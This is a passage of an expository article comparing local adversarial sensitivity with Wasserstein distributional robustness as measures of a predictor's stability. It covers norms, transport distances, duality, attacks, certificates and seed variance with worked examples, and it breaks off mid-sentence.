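# Local Adversarial Sensitivity and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness: Two Measures of a Predictor's Stability

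## What is perturbed and what is measured

A predictor is a function that turns an input into an output. It might turn a photograph into scores for "cat", "dog" and "ship", or a patient's measurements into an expected blood pressure. People who build predictors want them to be stable, and the word has at least two meanings. It can mean that the output hardly changes when someone slightly alters a single input, or that the average error stays low when the whole population of inputs shifts a little, as when a hospital replaces its scanners and every image comes out slightly darker.

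Local adversarial sensitivity is the largest change in a predictor's output when one input moves by at most a small distance. Wasserstein distributional robustness is based on the highest average loss over all probability distributions close to the original one, where closeness depends on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The two are easy to confuse, partly because their vocabulary overlaps. For example, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses "adversarial risk" for both perturbed inputs and shifted distributions.

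### Where the two ideas came from

Interest in perturbed inputs grew out of attacks on classifiers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. The problem became famous with neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took accurate image classifiers and searched for the smallest change to each image that would flip the answer. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint to see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, although many readers took it for a flaw of deep networks.

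Distributional robustness comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed what is now called robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst value in a fixed set. Others revived his idea in the late 1990s, but it can be too cautious because it treats every value in the set alike, so researchers turned to sets of distributions. The early sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, including some very implausible ones. Later authors preferred a neighbourhood around a reference distribution, typically the observed data. Pflug and Wozabal (2007) were the first to define that neighbourhood by how much probability must be moved, and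 how far, to turn one distribution into another. In these terms, the ball around a single input is Soyster's fixed set, with a new set for each data point.

### Risk, and the size of a nudge

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) represents an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, with a label y that is one of m classes. The network f returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the output is for that label. The most natural loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but this loss changes in jumps, and training needs a smooth one. Engineers therefore use a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

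Risk is the average loss over a distribution P of inputs and labels:

R(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)]

where E_P stands for the average under P. Nobody knows P in practice, so researchers average over a sample instead.

Measuring the size of a nudge requires a norm, a rule for the length of a list of numbers. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest single change. If every pixel of a 784-pixel handwritten digit changes by 0.1, the change has an l∞ size of 0.1 and an l2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If one pixel turns from black to white and the rest stay the same, both sizes are 1. An l∞ ball of radius 0.1, meaning all images within that distance of the original, therefore includes the faint overall change and excludes the white dot, while an l2 ball of radius 1 does the opposite. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*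 that neither norm is a perfect model of what people perceive. The choice of norm is part of any claim about stability, because a predictor can be stable in one norm and fragile in the other.

The direction of the nudge matters as much as its size. One digit classifier trained by Szegedy and colleagues got only 1.64% of test digits wrong, but changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. The l2 size of these changes was about 1.6, less than that of switching three pixels from black to white. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly. An average over random nudges would have missed the problem, which is why both measures take a worst case.

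### Moving a whole distribution

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, distinguish an adversary who alters the data points from one who alters the distribution that generates them. A norm is enough to measure a change to the data points, but measuring a change to the distribution requires defining how far apart two distributions are.

Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other: for each starting point, it says how much sand goes to each destination. Many plans do the job, and some waste effort. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the best one:

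W_p(P, Q) = the smallest value, over all couplings, of (average of distance^p)^(1/p)

For p = ∞, it is the smallest achievable largest move, ignoring moves that involve no mass at all.

Suppose all the mass sits at 0 and the target has half at 0 and half at 2. The only plan leaves half the mass in place and moves the other half by 2.

- W_1 is the plain average distance, ½ × 2 = 1.
- W_2 is the square root of the average squared distance, √(½ × 4) ≈ 1.41.
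- W_∞ is the largest move, 2.

If only one hundredth of the mass moved by 2, W_1 would drop to 0.02 and W_2 to 0.2, but W_∞ would still be 2 because it measures the greatest distance any mass moves, regardless of how much mass moves that far.

The order p can also change which plan is best. Suppose the original distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan shifts all the mass by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 2. The average distance is 1 under both plans, so they tie for W_1. For every p above 1, shifting all the mass by 1 is better, because raising distances to the power p gives more weight to the longer move.

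For any fixed pair of distributions, W_p never decreases as p increases. The W_1 ball of radius ρ around a distribution therefore contains the W_2 ball of the same radius and center, which in turn contains the W_∞ ball. The claim that a predictor withstands "a shift of size 0.1" means little without the order p.

### Whether labels may move

A data point has a label as well as an input, and the distance has to cover both. Bai and colleagues use

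d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and ∞ if y ≠ y′

This is label-preserving transport. A plan that changes the label of any mass has infinite cost, so every distribution at a finite distance from the original has the same proportion of each label. The reasoning comes from attacks on images, where a faint change to a photograph of a bus doesn't change its correct label.

That reasoning is sound for small moves but less reliable for large ones. When p is finite, the budget limits moves on average but sets no fixed cap on any single move, so even a modest budget could allow a few bus photographs to change so much that they show lorries. They would keep the label "bus", and a network that correctly classified them as lorries would incur a loss.

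Fixing the labels also excludes shifts that a user may care about. If a disease becomes twice as common, or clerks start mislabelling records, the new distribution is at infinite distance, however mild the change. A finite transport cost for changing labels would make these distances finite. The general theory permits this, since Kuhn and colleagues allow a very wide class of transport costs, provided that not moving has zero cost. Bai and colleagues note that a different distance would suit regression, where the label is a continuous number. However, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, keep the infinite cost in regression because it ties their method closely to two established ones.

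Even with labels fixed, the budget can mean different things. Bai and colleagues set one budget for the whole distribution, whereas Pydi and Jog limit each class separately. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and an adversary moves every cat by 1.41 and leaves the dogs in place. W_2 is 1 over the whole distribution but 1.41 over the cats alone, so a budget of 1 allows this shift if it covers the whole distribution but not if it applies to each class.

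### Two formulas, three choices

With these tools each measure takes one line. The local sensitivity of f at the input x is

S_ε(x) = max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

and the distributional risk of f is

D_ρ(f) = max E_Q[L(f(x), y)] over all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ρ

The ball contains P, so D_ρ is at least the ordinary risk, and the difference between them is the excess distributional risk. A third quantity, adversarial risk, has features of the other two. It is the worst loss within distance ε of an input, averaged over inputs.

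S_ε scores the predictor's output at each input and caps how far every input can move, while D_ρ scores the average loss and sets a movement budget shared across inputs. A toy example shows how much these differences matter. Let the predictor be f(x) = x, with squared error as the loss and ε = ρ = 1. Two cases are equally likely. Case A has x = 1 and label 1, so the prediction is exact. Case B has x = 5 and label 1, so the prediction is off by 4.

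**Output or loss.** Moving x by at most 1 changes the output by at most 1, so the local sensitivity is 1 in both cases. The ordinary risk is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. Changing the label of case B to 5 lowers the risk to 0 but leaves the sensitivity at 1, because the sensitivity formula doesn't include labels. TRADES, a training method by Zhang and colleagues (2019), accounts for the labels by penalising the ordinary loss plus the largest nearby change in the output. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, compared that sum with the worst nearby error measured against the true, noise-free function. For squared loss, with the two terms weighted equally, the sum minus the unavoidable noise always lies between half and five times that error.

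S_ε has a separate value at each input x, so summarising it as a single number requires choosing between the largest value and the mean. D_ρ is already an average over inputs. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an input that occurs once in a million cases can have a very high sensitivity but adds at most one millionth to the average loss, unless the shift moves other inputs towards it.

**A cap or a shared budget.** With the original labels, a cap of 1 on every move lets both errors grow by 1, so the adversarial risk is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. A W_2 budget of 1 limits only the average squared move to 1. The most damaging plan then leaves case A alone and moves case B by 1.41, for a distributional risk of about 14.7. Stefansson and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with squared loss and p of at least 2, distributional risk is adversarial risk with a separate allowance for each sample, under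 one overall limit. At p = ∞ every allowance is the same, so the distributional risk in this example is also 13. In classification, the budget goes to different samples. As Bai and colleagues describe it, an attacker can push images near the decision boundary just across it, use the rest of the budget on images farther away, and leave alone those the network already gets wrong.

With p = 1, the adversary can make the risk in the toy case as large as they like. They can move a fraction q of the total mass, taken from case B, by a distance of 1/q. The average move is exactly 1 however small q is, but as q shrinks, the squared error of that fraction grows like 1/q², and its contribution to the risk grows like 1/q. Stefansson and colleagues exclude every p below 2 for this reason. A count of classification errors cannot grow without limit in this way, because each case adds at most one error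 no matter how far it moves.

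## The case for measuring the worst change near each input

Someone who wants to get a malicious program past a filter can alter one file until the filter accepts it, even if the filter's average error over all files is low. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives such attackers as one reason to study the worst change near an input, and adds two that apply even without an attacker. First, random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas a deliberate search may find one quickly. Second, although programs match people at many recognition tasks, small changes to the input can often reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing, which suggests that they reach their answers differently than people do.

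The measure also suits decisions about individuals. If an invisible change to a patient's scan changes a diagnostic program's result, the program's stability on other people's scans doesn't help that patient. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier robust at x if it gives the same answer at every x′ within distance ε. This definition assumes nothing about the probability distribution of inputs, so a proof for one scan stays valid even if the hospital's patients have changed completely since training. However, the proof shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about a scan can provably give the same wrong answer for every scan near it.

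### Calculating local sensitivity

For a predictor with a single numerical output, S_ε(x) is the supremum of |f(x′) − f(x)| over the ball, meaning the smallest number that no change exceeds. We use the supremum rather than the maximum because the changes in a predictor that jumps may come arbitrarily close to this number without reaching it.

Searching the whole ball is hard. If the ball is small and the predictor smooth, however, the predictor is nearly linear inside it, and its gradient ∇f(x), the list of its slopes with respect to each input value, gives an approximation:

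S_ε(x) ≈ ε × ‖∇f(x)‖_*

The star marks the dual norm, the largest change that a nudge of size 1 can cause in a linear function with those slopes. If the nudge is measured in the l2 norm, the dual norm is also l2. If it is measured in the l∞ norm, the dual is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, because every input value can move by the full amount at once. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for the worst rise in the loss, with an error that shrinks like ε² if the gradient changes smoothly. The formula can still be misleading where the slope is zero. At the bottom of the curve f(x) = x², it gives 0, but the true sensitivity is ε².

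For a linear predictor the formula is exact. Suppose a predictor multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 colour image by 0.01 and adds up the results. Let ε be 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

- In l∞, the weights sum to 30.72, so the sensitivity is 30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.
- In l2, the length of the weight list is 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, so the sensitivity is about 0.017.

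The l∞ figure is larger because the l∞ ball contains images at an l2 distance of 1.74, and an l2 ball of that radius would also give 0.96. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* showed that the l∞ figure grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the average size of the weights stays the same. An image with four times as many pixels would allow a change of about 3.9, even though no pixel changes by more than before.

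Random noise doesn't add up in this way. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the output is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the worst change. Random noise is also a poor substitute for attacks in training. In the same paper, an ordinary digit classifier got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong. Training on attacked digits reduced that to 17.9%, but training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

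### Steepness and confidence

A related quantity is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest average slope between any two points in the ball:

L_x(ε) = sup |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖ over all pairs of different points within ε of x

Local sensitivity is never more than ε × L_x(ε), but it can be far less. For example, the function f(x) = 0.01 × sin(1000x) has slopes of up to 10, so with ε = 0.1 the bound at x = 0 is 1. But the function stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its actual sensitivity at x = 0 is 0.01.

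In classification, the effect of steepness depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) shows why in a short proof. If, within distance r of the input, the gap between the correct class's score and any other class's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then moving the input by d ≤ r reduces the margin by at most L × d. The prediction therefore cannot change until d reaches the margin divided by L, or r if that is smaller. With a margin of 2, L = 10 and r = 0.5, the prediction cannot change within a distance of 0.2.

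Using the slope near the input works better than using the steepest slope anywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtained guaranteed radii up to eight times larger this way.

The margin alone does not show how stable an answer is. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image network, ResNet-56, around one photograph. It starts at 10.2 and drops to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant loses its margin slowly, and its answer for the same photograph is guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily low loss and an arbitrarily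 high local Lipschitz constant at the same input. The theorem does not show that confident answers can change, because a steep function can oscillate without ever changing the answer, as the sine example does. The ResNet-56 plot is better evidence that they can.

### Combining many inputs into one score

Summarising local sensitivity over many inputs can hide the cases that its supporters care about. Suppose 99 patients have a sensitivity of 0.01 and one has a sensitivity of 1. The mean is about 0.02 and the 95th percentile is 0.01, while the maximum is 1. Someone who thinks every patient matters will want the maximum, but a maximum over a test set covers only the patients in it, and a maximum over every possible input includes images of static that no hospital will produce. Peng and Yang treat the mean and the maximum as two ends of one family of adversarial risks. The mean and the percentile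 both depend on how common each input is, so they require the data distribution, which the guarantee for a single input did not.

Another option is to choose what counts as failure and measure the size of the smallest change that makes each input fail. Carlini and colleagues describe scores that take the mean or median of this distance over inputs. The median is the radius at which half the inputs fail.

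All of these scores use the worst point in each ball, however many harmful changes the ball contains. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that worst-case accuracy therefore favours defences that work completely at some inputs over defences that work partially at all of them. That preference is right when an attacker can search the whole ball, because the attacker needs only one harmful change, but the number of harmful changes matters a great deal when disturbances are accidental.

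### What to compare the altered output with

Local sensitivity compares a predictor's output at x′ with its output at x. One can also compare a classifier's output at x′ with a label, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish the possible comparisons. Let c be the true labelling rule.

| Compare f(x′) with | What one must know | Can the true rule itself fail? |
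|---|---|---|
| f(x), the predictor's own answer | Nothing beyond the predictor | Yes |
| c(x), the true label of the original input | One label per input | Yes |
| c(x′), the true label of the altered input | True labels throughout the ball | No |

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error rate based on c(x) the constant-in-the-ball risk and the one based on c(x′) the exact-in-the-ball risk. If the predictor is right about every original input and no true label changes inside a ball, all three comparisons agree. These conditions nearly hold for faint changes to clear photographs.

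Elsewhere the exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball risks can favour different predictors. Suppose the true label is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below, the inputs −0.5 and 2 are equally common, and ε = 1. A predictor that switches at 0.7 gives a constant answer within each ball, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is zero. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is one half, because it is wrong at 0.3, which lies in the ball around −0.5. The true rule has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero and a constant-in-the-ball risk of one half. A more extreme case is a rule that reports whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Flipping any bit changes the true answer, so the correct rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. Once the ball covers the whole space, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out, a constant predictor minimises that risk.

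Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues both prefer the exact definition for these reasons, but ordinary data may not contain the information needed to apply it. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the first two bits of every input are equal and the label copies one of them, so no amount of data can show which one. Flipping one of the two bits makes the two candidate rules disagree, so any predictor has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least one half under one of the rules. Most experiments therefore use the label of the original input and a radius small enough that the label should still apply.

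### Attacks and certificates

Nobody can try every point in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, so in practice the true sensitivity lies between two estimates.

An attack is a search for a harmful point. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the loss, returning to the ball if the step leaves it. The change at the point it finds is a lower bound on the true sensitivity, and how far below the truth it lies depends on the search. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a score from any fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the attack would find failures if they existed. According to Carlini and colleagues, other researchers quickly showed that most proposed defences were wrong, often because the original tests used attacks that the defence happened to disrupt. Asante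 and colleagues prove that slopes have the same limit. The change between an input and any altered copy in the ball, divided by the distance between them, can only underestimate the local Lipschitz constant, so a radius calculated from such an estimate is not guaranteed to be safe.

A certificate is a proof that no point in the ball changes the output by more than a stated amount, which makes it an upper bound on sensitivity. Brau and colleagues review several ways to obtain one:

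- A verifier turns the network and the ball into a set of constraints and checks whether any point violates the claim. Doing this completely is NP-complete for common networks, meaning that no known method stays fast as networks grow, so many verifiers solve an easier problem and sometimes return no answer.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and requires many runs.
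- A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known limit on its steepness, so one ordinary run gives the margin and hence a safe radius.

The simplest way to bound a network's steepness is to multiply the bounds of its layers, but the result can be far too high. Ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's actual steepness is never close to that. Designers therefore usually limit every layer's steepness to 1 and then train for large margins.

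For accuracy, the bounds are reversed, so an attack gives an upper bound on the share of inputs on which the predictor is both correct and stable, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Brau and colleagues put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at 74%, but that figure comes from attacks, so the true accuracy could be lower.

A certificate can also be wrong because of flaws in the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model on 98.42% of test digits, but attacks inside the certified radius succeeded more often than would be possible if that figure were correct. More generally, a common method for estimating a layer's steepness approaches the answer from below, so if it stops early, the estimate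 is too small and the certified radius is too large.

### How much the result depends on the training seed

A certificate applies to one trained network, and a second network trained the same way may have very different certificates. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy. For each of 100 test digits, they then gave a leading verifier five minutes to prove that no l∞ change of a given size altered the network's answer.

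At ε = 0.007 the verifier certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. On a second task, finding frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of certified robustness reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains in 11 papers that report better certified robustness without confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points.

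Some of the contrast comes from the experiment's design, because stopping every network at the same accuracy keeps the spread in accuracy small. The standard deviation of certified accuracy also changes steeply with ε, and 28.9 points is its highest value. At ε = 0.006 it was 22.3 points, with an average of 81.6%. A digit that the verifier could not settle in five minutes counted as uncertified, so some of the variation may reflect how hard each network is to verify. The ten networks also used ordinary training, whereas many of the 11 papers used methods designed to produce certificates, and results from those methods may vary less. Even so, a comparison of two training methods with one seed each is weak evidence.

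Choosing the best seed is not a reliable solution. Le and Cao split the 100 inputs into halves and checked whether networks with many certificates on one half also had many on the other. For digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for Mars it fell as low as 0.311. When the correlation is low, each certificate is still valid for its own image, but a network's certificates on some images don't reliably predict whether it will be stable on others.

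### Language models

Researchers define the neighbourhood of a prompt by small edits that preserve its meaning, such as typing errors or a different layout, because text has no obvious counterpart to a faint change in every pixel. They also need a way to measure the distance between outputs. For text, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word-piece before and after the edit, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how much two distributions differ. For decisions, such as a model's verdict on an essay, he uses the probability that the decision stays the same after the edit. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) argues that comparing whole outputs is too crude, because an edit may affect only one passage.

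Certificates are harder to obtain for these models. Their attention layers, which let each part of the text influence the others, multiply functions of the input together, so they get steeper without limit as the input values grow. No single Lipschitz constant therefore covers all inputs, but each ball has a local one because the values inside it are bounded. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of the older convolutional image networks. They describe a method for other text classifiers that certifies a number of edits instead of a distance.

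Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, give a weaker guarantee, which covers random edits and holds with a stated probability. Their bound on the change in an output has two parts: the average shift that edits cause, and a spread around that average, which grows with the Lipschitz constant. They conclude that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure robustness if the average shift is large, and they propose subtracting a correction from the output. However, the average shift cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant times the average size of the edit, so a small enough constant would limit both parts. Their correction is still useful for large models, where retraining to lower the constant would be very expensive.

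### The choice of norm and radius

Critics of local sensitivity say that the ball is arbitrary. There is no natural reason to choose the l∞ norm or a radius of 8/255, and real attackers aren't bound by either. A malware author can rewrite most of a file as long as the malware still works.

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. They call norm balls a highly limited model that doesn't match real threats. They agree that passing the test doesn't show a predictor is safe against realistic attacks, but argue that a predictor that fails is almost certainly unsafe. They also argue that a claim without a stated set of allowed changes is either impossible or trivial to refute, so a precise set is necessary even if it is artificial.

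The precision of the measuring device can sometimes determine the radius. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that images with 8 bits per pixel discard all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to smaller differences. That justifies a radius of about 1/255, but a radius of 8/255 needs a separate argument that people would still see the same object.

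The claim about failure is convincing when a real attacker can make the changes in the ball, as someone uploading a digital image can. It is weaker when the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign, because a network could be fragile to faint changes across the whole image and still correctly read every sign with a sticker on it.

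## The case for measuring the worst risk over nearby distributions

A bank that uses a program to score loan applications makes or loses money on its applicants as a whole. If applicants' debts rise slightly relative to their incomes, the bank needs to know how much worse the program's decisions become on average. The program's largest reaction to a change in one application doesn't measure this. In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) therefore argue for testing predictors on shifted populations. Their examples are a credit model applied to people with higher debt-to-income ratios and a diagnostic program applied to older patients.

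Real shifts are also uneven. A new scanner may darken images of dense tissue a lot and leave other images almost unchanged. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, write the shifted input as X + Z, where the change Z can differ from case to case:

D_ρ(f) = sup E[L(f(X + Z), y)] over all Z with E[‖Z‖^p] ≤ ρ^p

Monteiro and Loubes run a less flexible test. They look for the distribution nearest to the data, in W_2, that has a chosen average for one feature. The smallest change that achieves this moves every data point by the same amount, so to raise the average age by five years, their method makes everyone five years older. Few hospitals' patient populations change this way, and D_ρ also covers uneven shifts that reach the same average within the allowed distance.

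Another argument is that the data are only a sample. Suppose twenty predictors all have a true error rate of 10%. On a sample, some will do better than 10% by luck, and a developer who picks the best will probably expect fewer errors than it will make. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) call this the optimizer's curse and show that it arises even when the sample gives an unbiased estimate for each predictor. They propose choosing the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a ball of distributions around the sample.

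### Why the distance should count how far mass moves

One popular alternative for defining nearby distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same value and ignores how far apart different values are. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show how this can cause problems, using a photograph that a poor camera took with too little contrast. They compare its distribution of brightness levels with those of the true scene and of a version so dark that most details disappear.

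| Distance from the observed photograph | True scene | Much too dark |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| W_1, in brightness levels | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any Kullback–Leibler ball large enough to include the true scene also includes the dark image. Gao and Kleywegt chose the images to show this, but the cause is general. The divergence does not distinguish a shift of one brightness level from a shift of a hundred.

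Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, raise a more basic problem with Kullback–Leibler balls. Every distribution in such a ball around a sample must give positive probability to each sampled point. A continuous distribution gives every point probability zero, so if the true distribution is continuous, the ball never contains it, however large the sample. A Wasserstein ball around the same sample contains both discrete and continuous distributions.

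### From infinitely many distributions to one number

The definition of D_ρ calls for a search over infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem replaces most of that search with the choice of a single number λ:

D_ρ(f) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( L(f(x′), y) − λ·d(x, x′)^p ) ] }

An adversary who moves an input from x to x′ gains the loss at x′ minus a penalty of λ for each unit of d(x, x′)^p. The inner supremum is the adversary's best net result for one data point, and the expectation averages it over the data. The budget does not appear inside the expectation, so the supremum can be solved separately for each point. The term λρ^p adds back the penalty for the whole permitted budget. A small λ makes the inner term large because distant moves are penalized little, while a large λ makes λρ^p large, and the best λ balances the two.

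Every λ gives an upper bound, for a simple reason. A distribution in the ball has a transport cost of at most ρ^p, so its risk is at most its net result plus λρ^p. The harder part is to show that the best λ leaves no gap. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this in a few steps:

1. Let V(B) be the highest risk that an adversary can reach with a transport cost of at most B, so that D_ρ = V(ρ^p).
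2. Take one distribution that costs B₁ and another that costs B₂. An equal mixture of them costs at most the average of B₁ and B₂, and its risk is the average of their risks. V is therefore concave, meaning that it never bends upwards.
3. At every positive B, a concave curve is as high as the lowest straight line that lies on or above the whole curve. The lowest such line with slope λ has the height λB plus the largest value of V(B′) − λB′ over all budgets B′.
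4. That largest value is the adversary's best net result at price λ with no budget, which the adversary can find one data point at a time. Setting B = ρ^p gives the formula.

The last step needs a technical condition to ensure that the best results for the separate points have a well-defined average and that a single plan can come arbitrarily close to that average. The formula can also fail at ρ = 0. Suppose all the data sit at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With any positive budget, the adversary can raise the risk to 1 by moving all the data a small enough distance. With no budget the risk is 0, but the right-hand side is still 1.

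As an example of the formula, suppose the loss is ax + b with a > 0, x is a single number and p = 2. Moving a point by t changes the loss minus the penalty by at − λt², which is largest at t = a/(2λ), where it equals a²/(4λ). This gain is the same for every point, so the excess distributional risk is the smallest value of λρ² + a²/(4λ). The minimum is at λ = a/(2ρ), where both terms equal aρ/2, so the excess is aρ. Moving every point by ρ gives the worst distribution. For vector inputs, Gao and Kleywegt prove that the excess is ρ times the dual norm of the slope.

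With a curved loss, the best move differs between cases. The earlier toy predictor f(x) = x, with squared error and ρ = 1, shows this on two equally likely cases with prediction errors of 0 and 4. When λ > 1, the best move for an error e is e/(λ − 1), so the first case stays where it is. The formula becomes the minimum of λ + 8λ/(λ − 1) over λ > 1, which is about 14.66 at λ ≈ 3.83 and matches the earlier result.

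Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, give conditions under which no search over λ is necessary. If the loss is the p-th power of a function with a suitable slope limit s, the distributional risk is exactly

(risk^(1/p) + sρ)^p

In the toy case this is (√8 + 1)² ≈ 14.66, the same answer.

### The worst distribution

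Suppose there are N data points, each with mass 1/N. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 support points. The adversary can produce it by moving each data point's mass to a single destination, except for at most one point, whose mass is split between two. The proof starts from the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the budget, at which a data point may have several equally good destinations. Dividing the mass among them is a linear problem with the budget as its only shared constraint, and such a problem always has a solution that splits at most one point.

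A single data point at 0 shows why splitting mass can raise the risk more than moving it all together. Let the loss be 0 for x < 1 and 1 for x ≥ 1, with p = 2 and ρ = 0.5. Moving all the mass by 0.5 leaves the risk at 0. Moving a quarter of it by 1 raises the risk to 0.25, and the squared Wasserstein distance is ¼ × 1² = 0.25, exactly ρ².

According to the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues, Wozabal proved in 2012 that a worst distribution needs at most N + 3 points, and later authors lowered this bound to N + 2 and then N + 1. If the loss is concave and the space bounded, N points suffice, because moving a whole data point to the average of two destinations is at least as harmful as splitting it between them. A developer can inspect the worst distribution like any other set of examples, because it is a list of altered data points in which one may appear twice.

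Sometimes no distribution attains the worst risk. Suppose all the data sit at 0, the loss is max(0, x − 1) and p = 1. Moving a fraction q of the mass by ρ/q uses the whole budget and gives a risk of ρ − q when q is below ρ. As less mass moves farther, the risk approaches ρ but never reaches it. If the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance, the distributional risk is infinite. Chu (2026) adds in *Concave Certificates* that a smaller radius does not help, because for finite p the risk is either finite at every positive radius or infinite at all of them.

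Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if p = 1 and the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the problem can be rewritten exactly as a convex program, which standard software solves reliably. Earlier methods used a global search that was slow and could miss the worst case. Neural network losses do not generally have this form, and computing the inner supremum for them is as hard as searching for an adversarial example.

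### A certificate with a fixed price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the problem manageable by fixing λ in advance. They use squared distance as the transport cost, so p = 2. If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, a large enough λ makes λ·d(x, x′)² curve more strongly than the loss. The loss minus this penalty then has a single peak, which simple gradient steps can find. Each training step moves a data point towards that peak and updates the network on the altered point. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

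Smoothness is essential here. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. The inner problem is NP-hard for these networks, so Sinha and colleagues use smooth units.

Their certificate follows from the fact that every λ gives an upper bound. With high probability, and for every radius ρ at once,

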